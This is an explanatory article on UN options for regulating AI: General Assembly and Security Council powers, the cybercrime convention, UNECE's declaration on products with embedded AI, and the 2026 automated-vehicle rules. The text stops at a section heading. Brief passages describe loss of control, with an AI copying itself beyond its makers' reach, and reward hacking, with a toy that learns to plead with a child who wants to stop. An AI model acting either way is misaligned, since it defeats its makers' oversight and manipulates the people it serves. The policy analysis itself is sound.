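# What the United Nations could do about AI: product safety declarations, treaties and the risks of AGI

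## What the United Nations can do about AI

Several bodies of the United Nations (UN), an organisation of 193 states, now deal with artificial intelligence (AI). They have issued a declaration on products that contain AI, written binding rules for automated vehicles and set up a scientific panel. They have also heard proposals for a treaty or a new agency to deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

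These efforts differ widely in legal force. A resolution that every state supports may not bind anyone, while a technical regulation on steering systems can keep a car off the market. The UN's members are states, and it cannot legislate for companies. Its decisions affect a company that sells AI products or is trying to build AGI only when a government passes a law, refuses a permit or enforces a sanction.

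### Kinds of AI and kinds of harm

Embedded AI is AI built into a product or service, such as a speaker, a medical device or a car, rather than offered on its own. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months as more capable ones appear. States have not agreed on a definition of AGI, which complicates any treaty on it because negotiators would have to specify what triggers the treaty's duties. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. These categories overlap. For example, a speaker may pass its owner's questions to a frontier model in a data centre.

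Suppose an oven with embedded AI misreads a sensor and overheats. The maker did not want this and can correct the software, withdraw the oven from sale and compensate the people it hurt. Authorities can count the fires and order a recall. The number of ovens sold limits the damage, and lessons from the early accidents help prevent more.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it, perhaps because it has copied itself to computers they do not run. Product-safety law relies on makers being able to obey it, but a company that has lost control of a system cannot carry out a recall order. Intervention is therefore useful only before the system exists or while its makers can still control it.

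Misuse is a separate problem, in which the system works as its makers intended but a person uses it to commit fraud or break into a network. Criminal law applies to that person.

### Who can decide what

The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, has the widest remit of any UN body but the weakest powers. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, it may discuss and make recommendations on any matter within the Charter's scope, which includes both smart ovens and AGI. Article 11 allows it to consider the principles of disarmament, but it must refer any question of peace and security that needs action to the Security Council. Article 12 bars it from making recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks for them. Under Article 13 it starts studies and encourages the development of international law, and under Article 14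 it may recommend ways to settle situations that threaten the general welfare. None of these articles allows the Assembly to give a state an order. However, it controls the UN's budget and can create subsidiary bodies, so it can set up a panel of experts or a negotiating committee on its own authority. It has used these powers in several resolutions on AI.

The Security Council can make decisions that all UN members have agreed, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. To use its strongest powers, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then decide on measures short of armed force under Article 41, including a partial or complete break in economic relations and communications.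 Article 2 bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, but makes an exception for enforcement measures of this kind.

In principle, the Security Council could order every state to stop supplying computer chips to a dangerous AGI project if it found the project to be a threat to the peace under Article 39, a test that a defective speaker would never meet. In practice, Article 27 requires nine votes and the agreement of the permanent members for any decision that isn't procedural. The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, and either can veto a measure against its own companies. The Council has held meetings on AI, and it could also open an investigation without declaring a threat to the peace, since Article 34 lets it investigate any situation that might lead to international friction.

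Technical rules come from less well-known bodies. The Economic and Social Council, which has 54 elected members, may draft conventions and call conferences under Article 62, and it sets up commissions under Article 68. The UN's rules for automated vehicles come from one of these commissions, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Specialised agencies are separate organisations that states founded by treaty and then linked to the UN. One of them, the International Civil Aviation Organization, adopts standards for aircraft and air traffic, and a state that departs from a standard must notify the organisation. Rules of this sort affect products most directly, because governments apply them when deciding whether a car may be sold or an aircraft may fly.

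Article 59 of the UN Charter directs the UN to start negotiations, where appropriate, to create new specialised agencies, which could include one for AI. The states concerned would still have to agree on the agency's founding treaty and join it.

The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, can bring governments and experts together, publish proposals and, under Article 99 of the UN Charter, alert the Security Council to a threat to international peace. But only a member state or the General Assembly's president can formally submit a draft resolution, according to *Action Phase*, a UN guide to Assembly procedure. A Secretary-General who wants an AI treaty therefore needs a government to take up the idea.

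### From a proposal to a treaty in force

States can bind themselves through a treaty, which usually passes through six steps: a mandate to negotiate, negotiation, adoption of the text, signature, ratification and entry into force. The UN Convention against Cybercrime has so far completed the first three. It is a good example of how long the process takes, partly because its subject is close to AI and partly because the big powers disagreed about it from the start.

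On 27 December 2019, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 74/247, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2020), which set up a committee of government experts, open to all states, to draft a comprehensive convention. The resolution already mentioned the potential misuse of AI. Russia had written it, and the European Union and the United States objected. It passed by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions, according to Gulf Today's *UN gives green light to draft treat to combat cybercrime* (2019). Well under half of the UN's members voted for it, but that was enough to start a treaty process that the opponents then had to join or leave to others.

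States disagreed about the rules for negotiating a cybercrime treaty before the talks began. The UN General Assembly (2021) settled the rules on 26 May 2021 in a second resolution with the same title, which provided for at least six ten-day sessions from January 2022. Russia's draft relied on the Assembly's own voting rules, which often require only a simple majority. Brazil proposed that the committee first exhaust every effort at consensus and then decide by two thirds of those present and voting. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*, a press account of the meeting, records that Brazil's amendment passed by 88 votes to 42, with 32 abstentions. The European Union backed the amendment because it would keep one or two states from blocking a result. Switzerland saw it as the best compromise between governments that wanted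 consensus and those that wanted simple majorities. China and Cuba opposed it.

The voting rule mattered at the committee's final session, which ran from 29 July to 9 August 2024, according to the United Nations' *Draft resolution for consideration by the General Assembly* (2024). CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*, a civil-society project's account of the final round, reports that Iran asked for votes to delete contested passages, including parts of the article on human rights, and lost. Under a strict consensus rule, Iran could have held up the whole text. Russia, which had wanted a treaty that covered many more crimes, disowned the title but did not oppose the convention.

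The Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, nearly five years after the mandate. The United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime* (2024) reports that it did so without a vote. Adoption settles the convention's wording but does not require any state to follow it.

The next step was signature, which expresses an intention to join. A state that has signed should not undermine the treaty's purpose, but it is not yet bound by the treaty's main duties. At the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, 72 states signed, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The Record's *US declines to join more than 70 countries* reported that the United States was not among them. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists thirteen more signatures between 22 and 25 September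 2026 alone, including India, Indonesia and the Netherlands. The signing period closes on 31 December 2026.

A state accepts the convention as law by ratifying it, which normally takes a domestic step and an international one. Viet Nam's president signed the national decision on 7 April 2026, and its ambassador deposited the document at the UN ten days later, according to VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight*. Qatar had ratified on 4 February and Azerbaijan on 15 April. By 4 December 2026 the convention had 96 signatories but only these three ratifications, according to Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*.

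A state may also ratify with reservations, which exclude particular clauses, so parties to the same treaty can have quite different obligations. All three states rejected the clause that would let a dispute go to the International Court of Justice, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Qatar also excluded three articles, including those on child sexual abuse material and on intimate images.

The convention enters into force ninety days after the fortieth ratification. That number was a compromise. CADE reports that Russia asked for thirty, to bring the treaty into effect sooner, and Mexico for sixty, to ensure broad support. Carl Thayer, an academic quoted by VietnamPlus, thought the fortieth ratification could come before the end of 2026, but the convention had only three in early December, so that now looks very unlikely. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’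 ‘subversion’* reports that Russia itself planned to send the convention to its parliament, with reservations, by the end of the year.

Nearly seven years after the mandate, the convention still binds nobody. A UN treaty on AI would not necessarily take as long, because governments can move faster when they agree on the need. Many opponents of the cybercrime talks thought the Council of Europe's older Convention on Cybercrime was already adequate. That convention had 82 parties on 2 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). AGI has no such rival treaty, but it also has no agreed definition, and far more money depends on it.

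AI has also become an issue in the UN's cybercrime negotiations. The committee that negotiated the cybercrime convention has a mandate to draft a protocol, an additional treaty that would supplement it, according to the UN Information Service in Vienna (UNIS Vienna, 2024). Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China has proposed making it a crime to spread false information intentionally with AI, and that Russia's much longer list of offences includes the criminal use of AI. The two authors object that the convention can already cover crimes committed with AI because its wording does not depend on any one technology, and they argue that states should first show what existing law misses. The United Kingdom, Norway and New Zealand have taken similar positions.

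The objection seems right for ordinary fraud and hacking, where AI is only a new tool for committing an existing offence. A protocol is also far off. The conference of the convention's parties cannot consider one for adoption until the convention has sixty parties, and in January 2026 states failed to agree even on the conference's rules of procedure, mainly because they disagreed about the role of civil society. The proposals on AI crime would also do little about loss of control. The committee's chair described the convention as an instrument that prohibits certain conduct by people, and it is hard to see whom a prosecutor would charge when nobody intended what the system did.

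### Majority votes and consensus

The General Assembly decides most questions by a simple majority of the members present and voting, so it can adopt a resolution over other members' objections. Abstentions do not count. Article 18 of the Charter requires a two-thirds majority for important questions, including recommendations on international peace and security. A resolution that treated AGI as a threat to peace would therefore probably need a larger majority than one on toy safety.

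Consensus means that the Assembly adopts a text without a vote because no state formally objects. It is weaker than unanimity, since a government may dislike parts of a text but let it pass and put its reservations on record. Roughly 80% of the Assembly's resolutions pass this way, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. The guide to Assembly procedure traces the practice partly to developing countries' dissatisfaction with voting. Powerful states also have reason to like consensus, because in a vote each counts for no more than the smallest member.

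One formal objection is enough to break consensus, but its effect depends on the forum. In the General Assembly, the objector can force a vote but will probably lose it, and may also lose any concessions the other side made in the text to win its support, so both sides have a reason to settle. In forums whose rules or customs exclude voting, such as the talks on autonomous weapons, a single objection blocks any agreement. A proposal for AI rules can therefore fail even with the support of 190 governments if its sponsors take it to a forum that doesn't vote.

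Resolutions adopted by consensus are often vague, because sponsors remove whatever the last few objectors cannot accept. The United Nations guide argues that consensus is worth this vagueness when nobody can enforce the text, because states that did not vote for a resolution are less likely to carry it out. That is plausible, though the guide gives no figures for how often states carry out resolutions adopted by consensus or by vote.

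### How a non-binding text can take effect

A recommendation gains force when somebody with power over a product adopts it. A legislature may copy its wording into national law, which saves drafting work and keeps the country's rules close to its neighbours'. A standards body may cite it in a technical standard, which manufacturers then follow when they design products. Buyers may write it into their contracts, so a supplier who ignores it loses the sale even if no law requires compliance.

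UN model rules already affect the lithium battery in a portable smart speaker. The UN's *Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* are not binding by themselves, but governments and international agencies have copied them into binding rules for transport by air, sea and road. A companion UN manual sets out tests for lithium batteries, including vibration, shock and short circuit, and standards bodies have built on those tests. Airlines and couriers ask for evidence that a battery has passed. A manufacturer has to meet the tests to ship its speakers, even if it has never heard of the UN committee behind them.

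Embedded AI could follow the same path, because the product has to pass a regulator, a carrier or a customer before it can do much harm. A frontier model does not always have to, because a company can train one and use it internally without selling or shipping anything. At that stage no buyer can insist on a UN recommendation, so a government would have to write the recommendation into a law that covers the model's development as well as its sale.

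## The 2024 declaration on products with embedded AI

UNECE tried this approach for products with embedded AI in 2024. Its Working Party on Regulatory Cooperation and Standardization Policies (WP.6) adopted a common regulatory arrangement (CRA), a voluntary text in which governments agree on the requirements a class of products must meet and how makers show compliance. UNECE followed it with a short declaration that government agencies sign to adopt the arrangement. Neither document creates a legal duty.

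### How Working Party 6 wrote it

WP.6 works on technical barriers to trade, which are the costs that arise when countries set different rules for the same product or make its manufacturer repeat tests the product has already passed elsewhere. Governments tend to send specialists to such meetings; the Czech Republic, for instance, sends its standards office, ÚNMZ. UNECE has 56 member countries in Europe, North America and Central Asia, according to Digital Watch's *United Nations Economic Commission for Europe*. That includes the United States but not China, which makes a large share of the world's toys and electronics.

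The AI project depended heavily on Markus Krebsz, a risk management specialist and honorary professor at the University of Stirling in Scotland. He had led it since early 2020, according to the university's *Human decisions and human rights should be at the core of AI* (2023). UNECE's *Update on WP.6 activities* (2023) records that WP.6 presented a preparatory paper at its November 2023 session and invited outside experts to join the project. Delegates adopted the finished arrangement at the next session, which UNECE had scheduled for 26 to 28 August 2024. UNECE publicised the declaration that autumn. The published version of the arrangement and the declaration, UNECE's *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (2024), is dated 30 October 2024.

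The participants in one UN working party adopted the declaration, and the General Assembly never voted on it. The University of Stirling made the decision sound bigger when it announced in August that the UN had adopted its professor's guidance, and described his audience in Geneva as representatives of all 193 member states. It also said the delegates acted "with a view to" signing the declaration, so even the governments represented there had not yet committed themselves to using it.

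An agency that signs the declaration pledges to adopt the arrangement, propose examples of how it could apply to particular products, and share data and lessons with other signatories. UNECE suggested starting with the agencies that sit on the World Trade Organization's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade, and it welcomes any other government agency that regulates products. Regulators from countries outside UNECE, such as China and Brazil, could therefore sign, but companies could not because the form is for government agencies.

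### Which products it covers

WP.6 has had a template for such arrangements, Recommendation L, since 2001. *WP.6 common regulatory arrangement for product conformity harmonization* (Lienesch, 2024) sets out its four parts: a scope statement, the product requirements, a clause on how makers show compliance and a clause on market surveillance, which is what authorities do to find and remove unsafe products once they are on sale. Lienesch coordinates WP.6's work on equipment for explosive environments. Such arrangements appeal to manufacturers of this equipment, who want to build it to one global standard, have it tested once and sell it everywhere.

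A talking teddy bear for six-year-olds might have a microphone, a speaker and a wireless connection. It would send what the child says to a generative AI model on a distant server, which would write the bear's reply. The company that sells the bear could change how it talks at any time by updating the software.

The arrangement covers the bear. UNECE defines the products in scope as those that have an embedded, upgradeable AI system or other upgradeable software, operate with some autonomy, and can make decisions that affect physical or virtual surroundings. The University of Stirling's examples include internet-enabled toys with AI, smart speakers, smartphones, security cameras, robots, civilian drones and medical diagnostic tools.

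Lienesch's template calls for a scope statement that identifies products by their customs codes, so that a port inspector can tell whether the rules apply to them. The AI arrangement lists no customs codes. UNECE calls it "overarching" and expects governments to write narrower arrangements under it for particular products. Until they do, its scope is unclear. Read literally, the definition leaves out a toy bear whose AI runs on a chip that can't be updated, though that bear could give a child equally bad advice. The definition also includes services, and the drafters count software used over the internet as generative AI, so a chatbot that isn't built into a toy might be covered too. If one company sells the bear and another runs the model, the arrangement doesn't settle which is responsible for what the bear says.

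UNECE left out autonomous wheeled vehicles and autonomous weapons, reasoning that other national or international arrangements already cover them directly. That is a good reason to exclude cars, since UNECE already has binding vehicle rules. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that it added the first global ones for fully autonomous vehicles in June 2026. But states are still arguing over whether to have a treaty on autonomous weapons, so the reasoning is weak there. Because the vehicle exclusion applies only to wheeled vehicles, civilian drones remain in scope.

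### Requirements and levels of risk

The product requirements are based on the premise that no product is free of risk. Each government decides how much risk it will tolerate, sorts products into risk levels and picks a method of conformity assessment for each level. Conformity assessment is a check, by the maker or a third party, that a product meets its requirements.

| Level | What puts a product there | Proof that UNECE suggests |
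|---|---|---|
| High | Possible direct harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights | Assessment by an independent third party |
| Limited | Could affect safety | The supplier's own declaration |
| Low | Does not use personal data "and/or" influence people | Nothing, or at most the supplier's own declaration |

These descriptions overlap. The bear records children's voices and influences what they think, so it isn't low-risk, but it could be classed as either limited or high risk. Its maker could argue for limited risk because the bear has no blades or heating element and any effect on safety is indirect. A regulator could reply that a six-year-old may act on what the bear tells her, and that children have a right to privacy. At the high level, the company would have to pay someone else to examine the toy instead of vouching for it itself. UNECE leaves the choice to governments,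 and if two of them choose differently, the maker faces the divergence that WP.6 set out to remove.

Other products fit even less well. A digital photo frame that sorts pictures by face uses personal data, so it probably isn't low-risk. It can hardly injure anyone, so it doesn't belong in the middle category either. But privacy is a fundamental right, so a strict reader might conclude that the frame needs testing by an independent laboratory, as hospital scanners do.

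For products where an error could do serious damage, UNECE wants people to keep making the decisions "wherever possible", and it says AI systems should not be able to override human control. Its main example is hospital equipment that uses AI for diagnosis. Even if the equipment can reach a decision alone, UNECE suggests keeping a human involved in the decision because of the risk to patients and questions of liability. It also suggests that human oversight might be obligatory for industrial robots that work next to people.

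Human oversight works well for a scanner, since a doctor has time to look at the result before treating the patient, but nobody can approve each of the bear's sentences before it speaks. Its maker could give parents an off switch and a record of conversations. That would keep the bear under human control in a loose sense, but the parents would read the record after the child had heard the answer. The phrase "wherever possible" exempts products that respond too fast for a person to step in, including some where oversight would be most useful.

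The remaining requirements are broad. Designers should reduce bias, protect people's freedom and autonomy, avoid harm to mental wellbeing and respect children's rights as defined in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Products should work fully in emerging economies and should not widen the digital divide. UNECE also lists technical protections against cyber-attacks, data drift and reward hacking. Data drift occurs when the conditions of use move away from those in the training data. Reward hacking occurs when a system learns to score well on its target without doing what its designers meant. For example, if the company trains the bear to keep children happy and measures happiness by the length of their conversations, the bear may learn to plead with a child who wants to stop.

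UNECE gives almost no way to measure any of this. An inspector can test whether a toy's paint contains too much lead because there is a limit a laboratory can check it against. UNECE sets no such limit for harm to a child's mental wellbeing, and it doesn't say how long an inspector would have to observe a child to detect that harm.

### How the maker shows compliance

At the limited level, the bear's maker would write a supplier's declaration. UNECE suggests the supplier state that it recognises the importance of the arrangement's principles and that its product complies with the relevant international standards. Recognising a principle's importance is much easier than following it, so the declaration's value depends mainly on the standards.

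UNECE names quite a few standards and other documents, and many are a poor fit for the purpose. ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards bodies, covers how a company manages its AI work, so a company could comply with it and still sell a bad toy. Several others are technical reports, which the standards bodies publish for information and which contain no requirements for a product to pass or fail. One of these, on functional safety and AI, is among the references UNECE recommends for the supplier's declaration. The list also includes recommendations by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and by UNESCO, which are policy statements addressed mainly to governments.

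The WP.6 declaration states that no standard can describe how an AI system functions fully enough for compliance to make a product safe. Testers cannot look inside the system, and it may behave differently in similar conditions. Lienesch's slides describe the purpose of standards as ensuring the same result for everyone, all the time, which is not possible with a bear that improvises its replies.

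UNECE's answer is to test the product in scenarios and then judge the remaining risk. For the bear, the testers would first list hazards: it might give dangerous advice, encourage a child to keep secrets from her parents, or pass recordings of her to a stranger. They would then list situations the bear is likely to meet, such as a child asking how matches work, a child saying she feels sick, or an older brother trying to make the bear swear. They would match the hazards to the situations, estimate how bad and how frequent each combination would be, and test the most likely and most dangerous ones. Finally, they would decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

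The outcome depends heavily on that last judgement. Suppose the tests show that the bear gives a harmful reply in only one of every 10,000 conversations. If 100,000 children each have ten conversations a day with their bears, that is 100 harmful replies a day. UNECE calls on regulators and distributors to make sure that such risks are tolerable and disclosed, but it sets no tolerable level and no method for choosing one. It could hardly have done so for every product from drones to diagnostic tools, so the arrangement depends heavily on the narrower ones that are supposed to follow.

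At the high level, an independent body would do the testing, and this is where the arrangement comes closest to a real commitment. UNECE writes that an agency adopting it signifies that it accepts third-party assessment of a product's AI on the basis of the common principles, whether or not a mutual recognition agreement already exists. (Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another's approval without repeating the tests.) If a Canadian laboratory had examined the bear, a Georgian agency that had adopted the arrangement would presumably accept the AI part of the report as it stands. However, the wording is loose, and an agency could change its mind without breaking any law.

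### When an update changes the product

Six months after the launch, the company replaces the bear's AI model with a newer one. The bear now remembers earlier conversations and is more fun to talk to, but it also answers questions about medicines, which it used to refuse to do. The bears in shops and children's bedrooms look the same as before, and the certificate on the company's website still describes the bear with the old model.

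UNECE regards software updates that change a product after sale as one of the main difficulties with embedded AI. A market surveillance officer can buy a kettle, take it apart and assume that the other kettles from the factory are alike. But a product that receives updates from a remote server may change after the officer has bought it, with no physical sign. Digital Watch points out that the updates may also come from outside the country where the product is used, which makes it harder for authorities there to track the changes.

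To deal with this, UNECE proposes regular, mandatory, independent audits of products already on sale. Auditors would use government-approved criteria with only two possible results, compliant or non-compliant, to test the product against the principles and standards it had to meet when it entered the market. If the bear's answers about medicines failed the audit, the company would have to promptly take the bear off the market and recall those already sold. In a critical case, the authorities would send an international alert so that other countries could act.

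This is the most useful part of the arrangement, because it means a product can lose its approval, but it is unfinished. UNECE doesn't specify how often the audits should take place, who should pay for them, what makes a failure critical, or how much an update can change a product before the maker has to apply for approval again. *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), from another UNECE forum that same summer, is firmer. Under it, an update to a car's AI may not significantly modify a certified function unless certification resumes. Under the product arrangement, the bear's maker can release its update before an auditor has checked it.

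The remedy also looks dated. UNECE writes of recalling products, which is the right response to a faulty heating element. For the bear, ordering the company to restore the old software would be quicker and would reach families who never hear about recalls, but the arrangement does not mention that option.

Enforcement is harder still when families order bears one at a time from foreign websites, because even a very good audit scheme does little if the seller has no office in the country. According to Digital Watch, WP.6 has been working separately on guidance on small parcels and online marketplaces, which draws on practice in the United Kingdom.

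### From a standard to an obligation

A voluntary text on products can acquire legal force through trade law. UNECE quotes Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under this article, a member that needs a technical regulation (a compulsory rule about a product's characteristics) must use any relevant international standard that exists or is nearly complete as a basis for it. The member may depart from the standard only where the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim.

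In the bear's case, an international standards body might publish a standard for conversational toys, perhaps drawing on UNECE's list of hazards. Companies would be free to ignore it. If a government then decided to regulate these toys, Article 2.4 would oblige it to start from the standard. Once the law was in force, a company that wanted to sell its bears in that country would have to meet requirements that began as voluntary. If the government instead wrote a very different rule, another WTO member whose companies lost sales could bring a case against it.

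Peru brought such a case against a powerful trading bloc, the European Community, over tinned fish. European rules reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, while an international food standard let related species carry the name with a qualifier, such as their country of origin. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body found that Article 2.4 required the Community to base its rule on the standard, and the Community later changed the rule as a result.

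However, Article 2.4 applies only when a government chooses to regulate, so a country with no law on talking toys can go on having none. The article also binds governments rather than companies. It can guide an inexperienced government, but it can just as easily hold back a strict one, because a country that wanted tougher rules for the bear than the standard contained might have to justify them. Since the agreement deals with goods, it probably covers the bear but not a chatbot that people use over the internet, although UNECE's arrangement covers services as well.

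The legal weight would also attach mostly to the standards that UNECE lists, because the arrangement itself has too little detail about the characteristics of any product for a government to base a rule on it. A government that wanted to escape a weak standard would find some support in UNECE's own document, where the drafters state that compliance with standards cannot make an AI product safe. That statement is close to an argument that the standard is "ineffective".

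The trade-law route can therefore work, but it depends on good product standards and on governments willing to legislate, both of which the arrangement encourages but does not provide.

### What governments have done with it

UNECE initially followed up on the declaration. When launching it, UNECE promised to invite governments to join projects on medical devices, electrical appliances and toys. In April 2025, WP.6's subgroups met in Geneva for a week of conferences on AI, according to UNECE.

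After the next full session, in September 2025, the working party's secretary, Lance Thompson, wrote to its experts that a regulatory agency could now sign the declaration on its own behalf, without a commitment from its whole government. He strongly encouraged them to explore whether their organisations could sign. He named no signatories, which he would normally have done to persuade others, so there were probably few or none after almost a year. The rule change suggests that agencies had been held back by needing approval from the rest of their government, although the declaration had always been worded for "a government agency". Perhaps nobody higher up thought the matter worth the trouble.

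The September session approved three texts, on gender and AI standards, on hydrogen and on risk management. None was an arrangement for AI in toys, appliances or medical devices. WP.6 also decided to meet every two years, so the next session is in 2027. No country can clearly claim to have changed a rule because of the arrangement, though agencies may have signed since Thompson's letter, and individual regulators may have borrowed from it without announcing it.

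WP.6 had reason to hope for more signatories, because it modelled the declaration on an earlier one about gender in technical standards, which had 86 by December 2023. The last four to join were UL Standards and Engagement and the standards bodies of Kyrgyzstan, El Salvador and Lesotho. A standards body can sign a text about how it writes standards without asking anyone to change a law. The AI declaration is for regulators and touches on which products may enter a country, so signing it is a bigger commitment.

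The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding rules for the same products. Both the Act and the UNECE arrangement treat riskier products more strictly, but this is not evidence that UNECE influenced the Act, because the arrangement's drafters cite it. Northern Ireland, which follows EU rules for goods, will apply the Act to physical products with embedded AI, according to UA.News' *Northern Ireland to apply separate EU AI rules*, which relays a BBC report. The British government gave a smart speaker with a built-in voice assistant as an example. It also said that online tools and downloadable programs are outside the rules unless they are part of a physical good, a distinction UNECE had left unclear.

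### Is a voluntary text worth having?

An obvious complaint about the declaration is that nobody can enforce it. An agency can sign it and do nothing without penalty, and a company can ignore it altogether.

UNECE presents the lack of obligation as an advantage, calling the arrangement a "flexible, non-binding methodology" that agencies can adapt to their own level of experience. This argument has some merit. A small country's product-safety office that has never examined an AI toy could follow the arrangement to sort the toy by risk, choose a form of proof, test the toy in realistic situations and keep checking it after it goes on sale. The office could start without waiting for legislation. UNECE can also revise the text as the technology changes, and it asks people who cite the arrangement to state which version they mean.

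Heidi Lund, the Swedish chair of WP.6, defends the project mainly on trade grounds. She argues that differing national AI rules could create new barriers, and that regulators should agree on measures that work for specific uses of AI. In 2023 Krebsz argued that proper regulation would encourage sustainable innovation and reduce trade barriers, in answer to critics who fear that any rules will hold the technology back. A company that can sell one design in fifty countries saves money, and it might spend some of that on better testing.

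These are sound reasons for having a voluntary text, but they would be much stronger if agencies were using it. Flexibility is supposed to make it easy to join, but in September 2025 the sponsors were still looking for signatures. The case for the arrangement as a practical guide also depends on the sector projects, because an inspector checking a talking toy bear needs test cases and pass marks, and the overarching text has neither.

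A treaty could turn some of the pledges into duties. States could promise to accept one another's test reports, which would give manufacturers certainty that a voluntary arrangement cannot. They could also promise to warn one another when an authority finds a dangerous product or update. The duty to warn seems more valuable for safety, because the same software may be running in dozens of countries and a warning from the first authority to find a fault could prevent some injuries in the others. Negotiators would also have to settle what the arrangement leaves open, including where limited risk ends and high risk begins, and when an update needs fresh approval.

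A product treaty would be slow to negotiate and hard to amend. If it took as long as the cybercrime convention, a toy bear designed when talks began would be obsolete by the time the treaty took effect. States could reduce these problems by putting the basic duties in the treaty and the technical details in annexes that are easier to amend, roughly as UNECE does for vehicles. But countries without a working product-safety office have a greater need for inspectors trained to test AI, which a treaty would not provide.

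Krebsz wants to go further than the text he wrote. When WP.6 adopted the arrangement, he hoped that it would lead to a UN treaty on AI, and he warned of a growing risk that humanity could lose control as AI systems gained autonomy. After the declaration came out, the University of Stirling quoted him encouraging states to consider a binding convention on AI systems that pose "systemic and potentially catastrophic risks". Such a convention could borrow a few ideas from the arrangement, including repeated audits and international alerts, but it would need different procedures for most of its work because UNECE's checks are designed for products that reach a market.

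## Binding UN rules for automated vehicles

UNECE already makes binding rules for automated vehicles, which use AI for far more dangerous work than toys do. On 24 June 2026 its vehicle forum adopted two texts with largely the same content on automated driving systems, the hardware and software that together do all of the driving under set conditions. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the states that apply it, probably from 30 January 2027. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a model that governments can choose to turn into national law.

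### The vehicle forum and its two treaties

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is a working party under UNECE, like WP.6. It meets three times a year, and any UN member may take part and join its treaties, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026). China can therefore help write car rules without belonging to UNECE. Carmakers attend, mainly through their international association, OICA, but only governments vote.

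The older treaty, the 1958 Agreement, works through type approval. As the European Commission (2015) explained in its proposal to revise the treaty, a government authority checks a type of vehicle or part against a UN regulation and declares that it conforms. The manufacturer then certifies that every unit it sells is identical to the approved one. Other parties that apply the same regulation must accept the approval, whereas mutual recognition was only a loose promise in the product arrangement. The EU has replaced more than 50 of its own vehicle directives with UN regulations.

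Parties to the 1958 Agreement adopt a regulation by a qualified majority of those present and voting. The UN then notifies all the parties, and the regulation fails if more than one fifth of them object within six months. Otherwise, it takes effect for every party except those that objected or said they won't apply it from that date. A state that loses the vote can stay out but can't stop the others, so it has less reason to fight over every clause.

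The United States never joined the 1958 Agreement. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before it goes on sale. A duty to honour approvals from foreign authorities would fit badly with that system. The 1998 Agreement lets countries like the United States write common rules without having to accept each other's approvals. Its parties adopt global technical regulations by consensus, and each government then decides how much of the text to put into national law. Parties may also keep stricter rules. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a party that finds it cannot use a regulation explains why to the forum in writing.

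The EU and Japan belong to both treaties, while the United States and China belong only to the 1998 Agreement. In Inside Global Tech's overview, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm expected the EU to add the new regulation to its approval system soon after adoption and Japan to follow.

| Party | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement | Likely route for the automated driving rules |
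|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Yes | Voluntary guidance; no federal safety rule so far |
| China | No | Yes | National regulation based on the draft GTR, with more detail |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Type approval under No. 185 |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Type approval under No. 185 |

The forum needed two texts because neither treaty was sufficient alone. A regulation under the 1958 Agreement would have had no legal force in the two countries with the largest robotaxi fleets. A GTR would have covered them, but it would not have given a German manufacturer an approval that Japan had to accept.

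### From draft to adoption

The work took about ten years. Canada's delegate traced it to earlier groups on intelligent transport and automatic steering, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of a website that indexes the forum's papers. The group that wrote the two texts started in 2019. In January 2026 the forum's subgroup on automated vehicles (GRVA) approved both drafts, and the United States published the global one for public comment.

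According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the experts found in May that the drafters had left out changes the group had already agreed, and corrected the text. They also discussed a proposal to count animals as road users, made by Sentient Futures, an organisation that works on AI and animals. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a car would have to respond to insects if animals counted as road users. The group postponed the question until July, after the vote.

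More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement voted on 24 June and backed the regulation unanimously, according to the AFP report *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, carried by CTV News. Thirteen parties to the 1998 Agreement, including the United States, China and Canada, adopted the GTR. The forum also passed 92 amendments to older UN regulations, many of which assumed that a vehicle has a driver and manual controls.

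UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but this was wrong for No. 185. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object and still calls the text a draft. Thirteen of the 62 parties would have to object to defeat the regulation, which would be surprising after a unanimous vote. GTR No. 26 has had formal status since June, but it binds a manufacturer only when a government writes it into law.

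### One vehicle from application to recall

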